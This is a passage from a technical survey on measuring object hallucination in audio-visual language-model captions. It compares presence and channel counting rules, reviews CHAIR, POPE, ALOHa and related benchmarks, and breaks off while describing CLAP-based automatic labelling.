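# Object hallucination in audio-visual captioning and its missing standard benchmark

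## What counts as a hallucinated object when a model describes sound and video

Audio-visual captioning means describing in free text what a viewer sees and hears in a video clip. Audio-visual language models do this by taking video frames and the soundtrack as input and answering in text. Their captions often name things that are not in the clip, an error that researchers call object hallucination. In captions of still images, researchers customarily count these errors using MS-COCO, a large collection of photographs with labelled objects. In May 2026, Jung, Jung and colleagues wrote in *Probing Cross-modal Information Hubs in Audio-Visual LLMs* that audio-visual captioning had no established benchmark for object hallucination, and they put together a substitute from classification datasets.

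The difficulty is partly practical and partly a matter of definition. A photograph has only an image, but a video clip also has sound, and an object may be present in one and missing from the other. This makes it harder to define when an object is "not there."

Other software is starting to use captions as input. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, lists controllable audio-visual captioning among the model's main new capabilities, including screenplay-like descriptions with timestamps. The team's next model, described in *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), includes a module that converts videos into detailed captions, so an agent can often work from the text without processing the whole video. If a caption mentions a dog that was never in the clip, an agent working this way has no easy way to notice the error.

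### How a clip becomes a caption

*Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the general design that most current models share. A vision encoder cuts each frame into patches and turns every patch into a vector, a list of numbers. An audio encoder does the same with a spectrogram, an image of the sound's energy at each frequency over time. Learned modules called adapters then project both kinds of vector into the space that the language model uses for words. The language model processes the frames, the sound and the user's instruction as a single sequence of tokens, the units it operates on.

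The general audio encoder in *Qwen3.8-Omni* produces about one token every 160 milliseconds, or about 62 for a ten-second clip. The model receives video and audio in temporal order, with written timestamps. Video usually takes up much more of the sequence. Jung and colleagues counted about 1,440 video tokens and 249 audio tokens per clip in Qwen2.5-Omni, an older model of the same family.

The model then writes its caption one token at a time. Each token depends on the clip, the instruction (Selvakumar and colleagues use "describe what you see and hear") and every word already written. The model never has to list the objects and check them against the clip. The word "dog" can enter a caption because of some pixels, because of a noise, or because the sentence so far makes a dog likely, and the finished text doesn't show which of these was the cause.

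### Objects, actions and omissions

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OmniHallu*, give a definition that covers every kind of hallucination. They take the set of true elements that one can derive from the input, and they call an output hallucinated as soon as it contains a claim outside that set. They then sort the false claims into four types:

- object: a thing that does not exist in the input
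- attribute: a wrong colour, size or timbre
- relation: a wrong spatial, temporal or causal link
- event: a fabricated action or a wrong order of events

The benchmark covers video captions and audio captions as separate tasks. The set of true elements therefore always comes from one channel, and the question discussed in the rest of this section does not arise.

Object hallucination includes substituting one object for another. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that describes apples as peaches. The survey also counts a wrong number of objects and a wrong location as object hallucination. Most counting methods use a narrower definition and check only whether the object is present.

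Omission is a separate failure from hallucination. If a clip shows a man and a cat while a kettle whistles, the caption "A man is cooking" leaves out the cat and the kettle but names no object that is absent. Hallucination rate alone favours captions like this, because a model that names fewer objects has fewer chances to be wrong.

Objects and actions are harder to separate than the list above suggests. In *On the Audio Hallucinations in Large Audio-Video Language Models*, Nishimura, Nakada and Kondo (2024) asked an early audio-visual language model what it heard in a set of clips, then sorted the false answers by hand according to whether the object, the action or both were wrong. Naming a trumpet in place of a tuba is an object error. They classed an answer about a woman playing a harp as a correct object with a wrong action, because there was a woman but she was not playing a harp. A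 program that collects nouns would also pick up "harp" and, if the clip contains no harp, count it as an invented object.

### Four states and two rules

*AVHBench* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark made up mostly of yes/no questions about clips, separates the objects in a clip into those that are seen and heard, only seen, or only heard. Absent objects, which are neither seen nor heard, make a fourth category.

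There are two reasonable rules for counting hallucinations from these states. Let V be the set of visible objects and A the set of audible ones. Under the presence rule, naming an object is a hallucination only if the object is in neither V nor A. Under the channel rule, what the caption claims about the object also matters. Saying that an object is visible is false unless it is in V, and saying that it is making a sound is false unless it is in A. The table applies both rules to a dog.

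| State of the dog | Presence rule, either sentence | Channel rule, "A dog stands by the gate" | Channel rule, "A dog barks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen and heard | correct | correct | correct |
| Seen only | correct | correct | hallucination |
| Heard only | correct | hallucination | correct |
| Neither | hallucination | hallucination | hallucination |

Every error under the presence rule is also an error under the channel rule, so the channel rule always gives at least as high an error count as the presence rule does.

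Suppose a clip shows a man chopping carrots with a knife while a cat sleeps near him. The soundtrack contains the knife hitting the board and a kettle whistling off camera. A model writes: "A man chops carrots with a knife while a cat meows. A steaming kettle stands behind him, and a radio plays in the background." The caption names six objects: man, carrots, knife, cat, kettle and radio. Under the presence rule, only the radio is hallucinated, because it is neither seen nor heard in the clip. The channel rule also counts the cat, which is described as meowing but makes no sound, and the kettle, which is described as visible but is only heard. The rate of hallucinated mentions for the same caption is therefore 17% under the presence rule and 50% under the channel rule.

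The choice of rule does not change the share of captions with errors, however, because this caption has at least one error under either rule. If the caption did not mention the radio, it would have no errors under the presence rule but would still be faulty under the channel rule.

Both rules are in use, though usually unnamed. Jung and colleagues follow the presence rule. They merge the labelled sound source of a clip with the objects that a detection program finds in its frames, and check captions against the combined set. Kim and colleagues follow the channel rule by asking whether a thing is visible in the video or whether it is making sound in the audio. *TAC* (2026), a work on timestamped audio captions, also applies the channel rule when it prompts a language model to answer such questions from a caption alone. The model is told to answer "No" if the caption describes an object as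 visible but not as making a sound.

The choice of rule can determine whether an answer contains an error. Selvakumar and colleagues describe a clip in which a helicopter flies over a city while the soundtrack contains only a crying baby and a child speaking. Qwen2.5-Omni's answer to a question about the audio included a helicopter whose sound was "clear and distinct". Under the presence rule, the helicopter is not a hallucination because it appears in the picture. They also describe a street scene in which a car and a dog are visible but silent and an ambulance siren sounds off screen. The model's description includes a running engine and a barking dog but omits the siren. That is two hallucinations and an omission under the channel rule, but only the omission under the presence rule.

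The main argument for the presence rule is that it takes less work to apply. It needs one list of objects per clip and a way to collect nouns. The channel rule needs two lists, and somebody has to decide what each phrase claims, which is awkward for a sentence like "There is a dog nearby". Another argument for the presence rule is terminology. If a visible dog is silent, "a dog barks" gets the dog right and the barking wrong, which looks more like an event error than an object error in Yang and colleagues' scheme.

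The helicopter example counts against the presence rule. Under that rule, a model could ignore the soundtrack, attach a plausible noise to each thing in the picture, and still score very well. A presence-rule test can show that a model invents few things, but not that it uses the sound, which is the reason for giving it a soundtrack. Many of the errors that only the channel rule catches are probably cross-modal hallucinations, which are false statements about one channel suggested by the other, as when a model sees a sleeping cat and reports a meow.

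### The zebra and the dog

Sound can also lead a model to describe an object that is in neither the audio nor the video. Jung and colleagues show a clip of a zebra braying. The model correctly identifies the zebra from the picture but mistakes the braying for a dog's bark, so its caption includes both animals. The dog is a hallucination under either rule. The audio was accurate, but adding it introduced the error, since a model without audio input would have had no braying to misidentify.

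Their explanation is that when the picture supports "zebra" and the sound supports "dog", the conflict is never resolved, and the wrong reading persists through the network's layers and ends up in the caption. As evidence, they compared 70 real objects with 70 hallucinated ones, all from the second clause of a caption, and measured the model's attention to sink tokens, which receive disproportionately high attention, as it wrote each word. Attention went mainly to sink tokens that both channels attend to when the object was real, but more of it went to sink tokens tied to a single channel when the object was hallucinated. This is consistent with their explanation, but by itself it is only a correlation. Audio-visual disagreement also leaves most of the hallucinations unexplained, since they count it in only 72 of the 175 hallucinated samples in their set of 363 animal clips.

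They add that such objects tend to appear in the second clause, often as something in the "background", and cite Nishimura and colleagues for the same tendency. In that earlier work, "background" was the most frequent noun in answers where both the object and the action were wrong. This is a narrower finding, because the word counts don't show where in an answer the noun appeared.

The evidence on position is much better for still images. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) divides the position of each object word by the length of the description and finds that hallucinated objects cluster towards the end. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) measures the trend in 1,500 captions from one image model, LLaVA-1.5. The share of object mentions that are hallucinated rises from 4.12% in the first claim of a caption to 6.81% in the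 second, 9.74% in the third and 17.92% from the fourth onwards. A preliminary analysis in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds the same trend in every model tested.

The cause of this is less certain. The 2023 study suggests that the model starts close to the image, then drifts from it because of earlier mistakes and growing uncertainty. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also describes a snowball effect, and notes that LLaVA-1.5 habitually opens with "This image features..." and continues with "In addition to...". The second phrase commits the model to naming something more, even if nothing is left in the image to describe. Another explanation also fits the figures. People and models tend to name large, obvious things first and smaller, more doubtful things later, so the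 error rate would rise even without drift.

There may be a further reason when the model describes sound. If the picture shows a zebra and the model infers a dog from the soundtrack, the dog is not visible, and "in the background" is the ordinary English phrase for something heard but not seen. The instruction to describe what one sees and hears also puts sound second. This is conjecture, and the image studies cannot test it, but it is consistent with a case in *Exploring Audio Hallucination in Egocentric Video Understanding* (2026), a study of first-person video. In that case, the visual scene led a model to report a digging sound, and the model added a dog barking as a background sound, but neither was on the soundtrack.

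Whatever the cause, caption length affects the score. Most hallucinated objects appear after the first sentence, so a model that stops there avoids them.

### Hard cases

Both rules assume that one can say what is in the clip. For a fair number of sounds that is not so easy.

Wind is the plainest example. Whether it counts as an object is a matter of convention. Zverev, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), who re-annotated the test clips of the sound-and-video dataset VGGSound, point out that its class "wind noise" is by definition audible and never visible. Wind is also hard to score as a sound. Selvakumar and colleagues use a language model as a judge to compare each caption with a reference, which is a person's description of the sounds. The judge's instructions include an example caption of a car interior that mentions the hum of the engine and wind outside. The reference mentions only a vehicle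 engine running smoothly, so the wind is counted as a hallucination and the caption scores 0.80 out of 1. The wind may have been invented, but a moving car does make wind noise, and the person who wrote the reference may not have thought it worth mentioning. A sound's absence from the reference shows that it is absent from the clip only if the reference is complete, a condition known as label completeness.

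Both rules can handle a narrator who is heard but not seen. "A man speaks" is correct, and "a man stands in the kitchen and speaks" fails the channel rule. The things the narrator talks about are harder. *SVHalluc* (2026), a benchmark on speech and vision, tests whether models can tell which spoken content has a counterpart in the picture, and when a narrated event happens on screen relative to when the narrator mentions it. Suppose a narrator explains that the eggs go in next while the frame shows only flour. The eggs can't be seen and make no sound, but the word is on the soundtrack. The caption "a woman explains when to add the eggs" would be accurate and "a woman adds eggs" would not, but a noun collector gets "eggs" from both.

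It is similarly unclear whether a clip of a beach contains a piano when an editor has added piano music in the background. Zverev and colleagues mark clips that have background music, a voice-over or static images, and exclude the background-music cases from their scores. This avoids the ambiguity but removes a good deal of ordinary video. At least one of the three marks applies to 40% of the clips.

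VGGSound's labels also pose a problem because they describe events, such as "playing volleyball", "skiing" or "people clapping", while a list of objects needs nouns. Someone must decide whether "playing volleyball" counts as evidence of a ball, a net and several people, or only of the ball. "Skiing" names no object, though a caption that mentions skis is surely right. Captions have the same problem, since "barking can be heard" implies a dog without naming one.

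The last difficulty is that labels and captions can name the same object at different levels of detail. VGGSound has a class for cattle mooing and separate classes for a cow lowing and a bull bellowing. Zverev and colleagues add the general label whenever a specific one applies, which is safe because every cow is cattle. But a specific label can't be inferred from a general one, so if the label is "cattle" and the caption mentions a bull, the bull may be there or may be a guess. Such guesses are common because a sound often isn't enough to identify its source. Nishimura and colleagues note that a working tractor and a lawnmower can be indistinguishable by ear. A model that avoided guessing would write "an engine", which is also the wording most scoring schemes are least likely to penalize, so a low hallucination rate can come from vagueness as well as from accuracy.

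### What a benchmark must supply

A benchmark for object hallucination needs four things, and audio adds a complication to each.

1. Clips. In ordinary video, picture and sound mostly agree, as Selvakumar and colleagues observe, so a model can guess much of the soundtrack from the frames. A test that is meant to separate the two rules needs silent visible objects and off-screen sounds in reasonable numbers.

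2. A ground-truth object set, the list of objects taken to be truly present in each clip. It has to be complete, or correct mentions will count as hallucinations. For the presence rule one list is enough. For the channel rule every entry needs two marks, visible and audible. *OmniCapBench* (2026), a captioning benchmark with 786 annotated videos, records a further link, connecting a dog's bark to the shot that shows the dog.

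3. A way to find objects in free text. Somebody, or some program, has to extract the nouns, match "puppy" to "dog", and decide what to do with "barking". Under the channel rule the same step must also work out whether each phrase is about sight or sound.

4. A score. CHAIR, the usual one for still images, counts objects that captions name and the ground-truth set lacks. Since the cheapest way to lower such a count is to write less, it needs a companion measure of how much the caption gets right, and Jung and colleagues report an F1 score next to their hallucination rates to cover both the richness and the accuracy of captions.

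## The image benchmark: MS-COCO labels and the CHAIR score

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) supplied all four of these for still images in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. They took photographs and object labels from MS-COCO, wrote a program that finds objects mentioned in captions, and proposed a score called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which researchers still use in much the same form. CHAIR works because, for 80 kinds of object, a missing MS-COCO label is good evidence that the object is not in the photograph. Labels with this property are hard to get for video with sound.

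### The photographs and their labels

For *Microsoft COCO* (2014), Lin, Maire and colleagues wanted photographs of everyday scenes with many objects in their usual surroundings. An image search for "dog" tends to return a large dog in the middle of the frame, so they searched for pairs such as "dog + car", which also brought in many other objects. The dataset has 328,000 photographs with an average of 7.7 labelled objects each, compared with 3.0 in ImageNet, a larger dataset from a few years earlier.

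To choose the categories, the MS-COCO researchers combined an older dataset's list with frequent words for visually identifiable objects, and asked children aged four to eight to name everything they could see around them. The researchers then voted on the candidates and kept 91. All of them are "things", meaning countable objects with a clear outline, rather than "stuff" such as sky, street and grass. The researchers also kept to the words people ordinarily use, so there is a category for dogs but none for mammals or German shepherds.

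Asking about each of the 91 categories for every photograph would have cost too much, so Lin and colleagues sorted the categories into 11 groups. A paid online worker first said whether the photograph contained anything from a group, such as animals, and if so, marked which categories. Eight workers did this for each photograph, and a category counted as present if any of them marked it. Other workers later located and outlined the individual objects, and could reject a category marked by mistake.

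The any-of-eight rule is the main reason the labels miss so few objects. If each worker independently overlooked a particular chair half the time, all eight would overlook it in only 0.4% of cases. Real oversights are not independent, because a tiny or half-hidden object is hard for everyone to see. Still, Lin and colleagues report that several workers, with their answers pooled, found more of the objects than any single expert did.

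### From a caption to two rates

CHAIR uses the 80 object categories from the MS-COCO segmentation challenge, a contest in outlining objects. The program splits a caption into words, makes plurals singular and looks up each word in a list of synonyms. The list maps "player" to person, and "puppy", "chihuahua" and "poodle" to dog. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses the dog example to explain that, without this step, a caption with "dog" would count as wrong whenever the ground truth said "puppy". A special rule keeps "hot dog" from counting as a dog. The program ignores words that match none of the 80 categories.

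The ground-truth object set is the union of the categories that the workers labelled in the photograph and the categories that the same program finds in the reference captions. MS-COCO has at least five reference captions per photograph. Rohrbach and colleagues used both sources because either one alone wrongly raised the measured hallucination rates. MS-COCO has a label for dining tables but none for coffee tables or side tables, which people also call "tables", and caption writers often leave out objects that are plainly visible.

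The two rates are then:

C_S = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

C_I = hallucinated object mentions / all object mentions

In an invented example, the ground-truth set for one photograph is person, dog and frisbee, and the model writes "A man throws a frisbee to his puppy near a bench." The program finds person, frisbee, dog and bench, and counts the bench as hallucinated because it is not in the set. A second photograph has a cat and a laptop, and the caption reads "A cat sleeps on a laptop beside a lamp." The program finds the cat and the laptop, which are both correct. It ignores the lamp, whether or not there is one, because lamps are not among the 80 categories. One of the two captions contains a hallucinated object, so C_S is 50%. One of the six object mentions is hallucinated, so C_I is about 17%.

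### What the score showed in 2018

Most captioning models of the time wrote one sentence of about nine words. Rohrbach and colleagues found that between 7.4% and 17.7% of these captions named at least one absent object, depending on the model. Furniture made up 20–50% of the hallucinated objects, and the dining table was the most frequent for nearly every model. "Table" is also the word that fits its MS-COCO label worst, so some of these cases may have been differences in wording rather than hallucinations.

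CHAIR was needed because the usual caption scores did not reliably penalize hallucination. CIDEr, METEOR and SPICE measure how closely a caption resembles the reference captions. For a photograph of a woman on the phone, one model's caption described her as talking on a cell phone "while sitting on a bench", but there was no bench. CIDEr gave this caption 0.87, and gave 0.54 to another model's caption that described her only as talking on a cell phone. Across captions from three models, correlations between these scores and the absence of hallucination ranged from 0.17 to 0.32.

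Training a model to raise its CIDEr score could also make it hallucinate more. Such training raised TopDown's CIDEr from 107.6 to 117.2 and its C_S from 8.4% to 13.6%. Four years later, Dai and colleagues found the same effect in a larger model, VinVL Base. On photographs of objects outside its captioning data, CIDEr rose from 83.1 to 87.5 and C_S from 21.2% to 32.1%. But on MS-COCO photographs, OFA Large hallucinated slightly less after the same kind of training.

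Rohrbach and colleagues also asked people to rate captions of 500 photographs from one to five. Combining CIDEr with a score for the absence of hallucination raised the correlation with these ratings only slightly, from 0.28 to 0.32. CHAIR has mostly been used alongside measures of caption quality.

### Why a missing label matters

CHAIR counts an object as hallucinated if it recognizes the object in a caption but the photograph has no label for it. This works only if the labels are complete for the 80 categories that CHAIR can recognize. A photograph of a kitchen contains tiles, taps and light switches that MS-COCO does not label, but these don't affect the score because CHAIR ignores the same words in captions. Labeling a photograph completely therefore means answering 80 yes/no questions, which people can realistically do.

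Suppose a photograph shows a woman, an oven, a bowl and, half hidden behind a counter, a chair that every annotator overlooked. A model writes "A woman stirs a bowl next to an oven, with a chair behind her." All four objects are in the photograph, but if the reference captions don't mention the chair either, the caption gets a C_I of 25% and counts as hallucinated. The same caption without the chair would get a perfect score.

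Such errors add up quickly in C_S. If a caption names n objects, all of them present in the image, and each has a probability m of lacking a label, the caption counts as hallucinated with probability 1 − (1 − m)^n. With five objects and m at 2%, that is almost 10%.

The best figures on how complete the MS-COCO labels are come from work on POPE, a 2023 benchmark that uses the same labels differently. POPE tests a model with questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?", so it needs no program to find objects in free text, and caption length doesn't affect the result. In its most common version, each of 500 photographs gets three questions about labelled objects, where the right answer is yes, and three about categories not labelled in that photograph, where the right answer is no. The "no" questions come in three versions, which cover random objects, objects that are frequent in the dataset,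 or objects that often occur together with those in the photograph (the "adversarial" version). POPE can't show which objects a model would mention unprompted in a description, and yes/no tests for sound have the same limit.

Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck all of these answers for *RePOPE*. Of the "no" labels, 1.7% were wrong and another 4.3% were ambiguous. The original workers had missed people in the background or behind glass, chairs hidden by a tennis player, and a thin strip of carrot in some coleslaw. The error rate was 0.3% for random objects, 2.6% for frequent objects and 2.2% for adversarial objects. Missing labels are therefore most common among objects one would expect in the scene, which are also the objects a caption is most likely to mention.

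The "yes" labels were worse, with 9.3% wrong and 13.8% ambiguous. Workers had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. One would expect roughly this result when any one of eight workers can add a category, even with later checks. Such errors cause CHAIR to miss real hallucinations, since a caption that mentions the non-existent laptop passes.

CHAIR can recover some missing labels from the reference captions, which POPE does not use. It probably doesn't recover many labels for objects that are hard to spot, because someone describing a plate of food in one sentence is unlikely to mention a strip of carrot that eight labellers overlooked.

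Even these fairly low error rates can change a ranking. Of 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested, InternVL2.5-26B came first on average with the original labels and tenth with the corrected ones. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers some questions after one look at the image and examines others further. Of its one-look answers on POPE, 234 were wrong by the original labels. The corrected labels make 137 of these right and remove 41 as ambiguous, which leaves 56 wrong. One-look answers are presumably the easier ones, so label errors probably make up a smaller share of the mistakes in the full set. But that share grows as models improve.

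### Wording and length

CHAIR matches words without considering their context. The standard example is "orange", which it counts as the fruit even when a caption uses it for the colour. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* lists other cases. If a caption of an empty park says it looks like a great place for people to enjoy the afternoon, CHAIR counts a hallucinated person. If a caption quotes text on a shirt that includes the word "cat", CHAIR counts a cat. It also doesn't distinguish one person from two, so it misses an invented second person. The researchers dropped "orange" from their main analyses and found that keeping it led to the same conclusions. Errors like this probably matter little when comparing versions of the same model, and more when comparing models that use the word "orange" at different rates.

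Caption length is a bigger problem. In 2018 Rohrbach and colleagues found no obvious link between a model's average caption length and its hallucination rate, but all of their captions were short. Models now write whole paragraphs. *Contrast Where It Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran CHAIR on 500 MS-COCO photographs with two limits on caption length. The table gives the results for three models without any correction method. Recall is the share of the photographed objects that the captions mention.

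| Model | Limit in tokens | C_S | C_I | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 64 | 25.2% | 8.8% | 55.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 128 | 53.0% | 15.6% | 71.1% |
| InternVL3-9B | 64 | 16.2% | 6.7% | 48.4% |
| InternVL3-9B | 128 | 31.8% | 9.6% | 64.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64 | 17.2% | 6.8% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 128 | 31.2% | 8.6% | 56.8% |

C_S would rise with caption length even if models made no more errors per object. If 5% of mentions are wrong, a caption with three objects has a 14% chance of containing an error, and a caption with ten has a 40% chance. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, doubling the length limit raised C_I by about a quarter and C_S by about four fifths, so most of the increase in C_S came from naming more objects. The best model of 2018 had a C_S of 7.4%, while much more capable models now score around 30%, because the older model wrote one sentence and the newer ones write several.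 These scores are therefore not comparable.

The rest of the increase comes from later mentions being wrong more often. *Robustness of Internal Signals* tested a detector that used only an object's position in the caption. It reached an average AUROC of 79.7 across six models, where guessing gives 50. The best of seven methods that use the model's internal signals or output probabilities reached 81.3.

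Papers usually address this by fixing the length limit and reporting recall or an F1 score, which combines recall with the share of mentions that are correct. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (Jeong, Choi and Yu, 2026) shows why this is necessary. OPERA, an existing method for reducing hallucination, cut the C_S of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 31.6% to 20.2%, but F1 also fell, from 70.8 to 63.8. The two CHAIR rates can also move in opposite directions. With one variant of Jeong and colleagues' own method, C_S for LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 52.6% to 39.2%, while C_I rose from 15.6% to 29.7% because the change made the model repeat itself. A hallucinated object mentioned five times in one caption counts once toward C_S and five times toward C_I.

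Researchers still use the test despite this. Jeong and colleagues also use 500 MS-COCO photographs, and *Robustness of Internal Signals* uses 5,000. At the 128-token limit, the five more recent models in Li and colleagues' comparison have C_S values between 26.0% and 33.6% and C_I values between 8.6% and 9.7%. All five are small models with downloadable weights, so the figures describe the kind of model researchers commonly test rather than the best systems available.

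### Beyond 80 categories

The fixed vocabulary is limiting even for photographs. Dai and colleagues extended it by hand for NoCaps, a captioning dataset that covers many more kinds of object. They merged its 600 classes into 139 broader categories. The method stays the same, but someone has to repeat the work for each new dataset.

Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ALOHa*, removed the list altogether. Their score works in three steps.

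1. Extraction. A language model, ChatGPT in the original version, lists the visible objects that the caption mentions. It does the same for the reference captions. An object detector adds whatever it finds in the image to the reference list.

2. Clean-up. For every reference object with a description, such as "white shirt", the program adds the plain noun "shirt". A caption can then be less specific than the reference without a penalty, though "purple shirt" still counts against it. If a caption offers alternatives, such as "a fork or knife", the program tries both. Objects that the caption presents as merely possible drop out.

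3. Matching. A second model turns every object into a vector, so that the program can compare meanings on a scale from 0 to 1. The program then pairs caption objects with reference objects one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity. The similarity within a pair is the score s of that caption object.

The score for the whole caption is that of its worst object:

ALOHa = the minimum of s(c) over all objects c in the caption

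Suppose the reference objects are a man, a guitar and a dog, and the caption is "A man plays a violin beside a dog." The man and the dog match exactly and score 1. The violin pairs with the guitar and might score 0.6. The caption's score is the minimum, in this case 0.6, so correct objects cannot make up for an invented one, however many there are. CHAIR would find only the person and the dog, and report no error.

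Petryk and colleagues tested how often each score identified the hallucinated object in a faulty caption. On captions of NoCaps photographs in which they had swapped one object for another, ALOHa succeeded in 45% of cases and CHAIR in 14%. On a similar set made from MS-COCO photographs, CHAIR succeeded in 79% and ALOHa in 40%. The swapped objects in that set all came from the MS-COCO categories, which is the best possible case for a fixed list. The result still shows that an open-vocabulary score is less accurate than a good fixed list where one exists.

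Graded similarity can also score a hallucinated object too highly. In one example, ALOHa gave a hallucinated electric guitar a high score because the references mentioned an acoustic one. CHAIR missed it too, because it has no category for guitars. ALOHa's results may also be hard to reproduce, since the company behind a language model can change or withdraw it. More importantly, ALOHa still needs reference captions that cover what is in the image. Petryk and colleagues acknowledge that it does worse than reference-free methods when those captions are sparse. An open vocabulary lets ALOHa recognize any object in a caption, but it also makes complete labels harder to achieve, because the references have to cover everything a model might mention.

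OpenCHAIR, which Ben-Kish and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses synthetic images to cover a wide variety of objects. A language model writes captions about many different objects, an image generator produces pictures from them, and a language model checks the objects in a tested model's caption against the original caption. This makes it easier to cover rare objects. But the image generator also adds details that are missing from the original caption, and the benchmark may penalize a model for describing them correctly.

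### An early attempt with video

Ullah and Mohanta (2022), in *Thinking Hallucination for Video Captioning*, tried to carry the idea over to video. They noted that video captioning datasets lacked the object labels that CHAIR relies on, and so took their ground truth from reference captions alone. They worked with MSVD, which has 1,970 short clips with about 40 captions each, and MSR-VTT, which has 10,000 clips with 20 captions each. A language-processing program collects the objects and actions from these captions. Their score, COAHA, adds a penalty for hallucinated objects to one for hallucinated actions:

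COAHA = OH + AH

OH = the sum of d(h) over all hallucinated objects h, divided by T

Here d(h) is the average distance in meaning between the object h and all the objects in the reference captions, and T is the average length of those captions. AH does the same for actions. Lower is better. For a clip of a man riding a motorcycle, "A man is riding a car" scores 5.10 and "A man is riding a horse" scores 8.12, because a horse is further from the reference objects in meaning. "A man is playing with a toy" gets both the action and the object wrong and scores 15.97. (The published formula must leave out a scaling factor. A distance based on the cosine between two vectors can't exceed 2, and dividing it by a caption's length only makes it smaller.)

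Grading errors by distance is sensible, but averaging over all reference objects weakens it. If the references mention a man, a motorcycle and a road, the model might write "motorbike", which the program doesn't match to "motorcycle". The distance to "motorcycle" may be only 0.1, but if the distances to "man" and "road" are 0.7 and 0.6, the average is 0.47. The penalty for a harmless synonym therefore depends on what else is in the clip. ALOHa avoids this by pairing each object in the caption with a single reference object.

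The larger problem is that the reference captions are incomplete. Forty captions of one clip will mention more than five would, but people who describe a clip in one sentence tend to choose the same main event. A model that correctly mentions a bottle on a shelf behind the motorcyclist is therefore likely to be penalised. Ullah and Mohanta used the score to show that changes to their model reduced hallucination on MSVD, from 10.57 to 7.02. They did not compare the score with human judgements of which captions contain hallucinations. Their model uses only frames and motion, so the soundtrack does not affect its captions.

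### What does not carry over to clips with sound

Most of CHAIR would work on any kind of input. Its two formulas only require counting, and a program can look for nouns in a video description as easily as in a photo caption. The photographs and their labels are harder to adapt.

MS-COCO photographs have no sound, so an audio-visual language model never has to use its audio input on the test. The result gives some information about the model's visual processing, but it can't reveal errors that start with sound. For example, one model mistook a zebra's bray for a bark and added a dog to the caption.

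The categories are a poor fit too, because people chose them at every stage for what they look like. The 80 that CHAIR uses include people, ten kinds of animal and eight kinds of vehicle, all of which make recognizable noises, but no musical instruments, sirens or power tools. Rain, wind and waves would have fallen under "stuff", which Lin and colleagues left out on purpose. In the earlier caption about the man chopping carrots, CHAIR can recognize the man, the carrots, the knife and the cat, but it has no category for the kettle or the radio. It would therefore miss the invented radio and report a hallucination rate of zero.

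Jung and colleagues extended CHAIR's vocabulary to sound classes, but the labels for each new category must also be complete. For example, someone has to check every clip for kettles before a missing "kettle" label can be taken to mean that a clip contains no kettle.

Clips also change. A dog may run through the picture in the eighth second of ten, and labels based on a single frame from another moment would make a correct mention of it count as a hallucination. Labelling many frames per clip is feasible for a test set. Lin and colleagues took about 20,000 worker hours to find the categories in 328,000 photographs, or under four minutes per photograph for all eight workers combined. At that rate, labelling ten frames in each of 500 clips would take roughly 300 hours. A longer list of categories would add to that, as would listening to the clips. Even so, the labelling work alone does not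 explain why nobody has an equivalent for clips with sound.

The most important difference is that an MS-COCO label records only that an object is visible, which is not enough for either of the two rules for clips. Under the channel rule, CHAIR would wrongly accept a caption that says a dog barks when the dog is visible but sleeps through the whole clip. Under the presence rule, even with complete visual labels for every frame, CHAIR would count a correct mention of an ambulance as a hallucination if its siren is heard outside but it is never seen.

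## Checking what models say they hear: human labels and sound-event labels

When a clip has no list of audible objects, a person can still listen to it and judge whether a sentence about it is true. In January 2024, Nishimura and colleagues did this for an audio-visual language model, in what seems to be the first direct count of its kind. They asked Video-LLaMA-7B "What do you hear?" about clips from the FAVDBench test set, then labelled 1,000 of its sentences by hand as hallucinated or not.

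### A thousand sentences

Shen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-grained Audible Video Description*, built FAVDBench from 11,424 YouTube clips, each five or ten seconds long. One worker described each clip in a summary sentence, four to six sentences about the picture and one or two about the sound, and two others checked the description. Workers were told not to guess or include the content of speech. Keeping sound and picture apart seems to suit the channel rule, but one or two sentences can't list every sound, and the dataset's own scores don't count inventions. EntityScore, for example, combines the share of reference nouns that a caption repeats with the overall similarity of the two noun lists, so a caption that repeats every reference noun and adds an imaginary dog loses very little.

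Nishimura and colleagues therefore needed their own labels. They found hallucinations in 323 of the 1,000 sentences. (Their abstract gives 332, but the three types of error add up to 323.)

| What is wrong | Sentences | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 141 | 44% | a piano, when the instrument is a marimba |
| Action | 99 | 31% | a chainsaw cutting wood, when it is lying on the floor |
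| Both | 83 | 26% | a baby crying, when there is no baby |

It is not entirely clear from their chart what each of the two smaller counts refers to. On either reading, between 22% and 24% of all the sentences named a wrong object.

Most of the pure object errors seem to involve musical instruments, with the model naming a common instrument instead of a rare one, such as a violin instead of an erhu. This may be due as much to the clips as to the model, since 24 of FAVDBench's 71 subject classes are instruments. Street scenes would probably produce a different mix of errors.

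Some of the verdicts are odd for a question about sound. The reason given for rejecting the crying baby is that no baby appears in the video. When the model reported a man speaking at a podium with a microphone, the labellers marked the microphone as wrong because it does not appear. A baby crying off screen would be a correct answer to "What do you hear?" under either rule, so the absence of a visible baby does not show that the answer is wrong. Human labellers need a stated rule as much as a program does. Nishimura and colleagues also do not report how often two labellers agreed.

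### Automating the verdicts

They then tried to reproduce the labels automatically with CLAP, a type of model that turns sounds and sentences into vectors in a shared space, so that a sound lies close to a sentence that describes it. They counted a sentence as hallucinated if its similarity to the soundtrack fell below a threshold.

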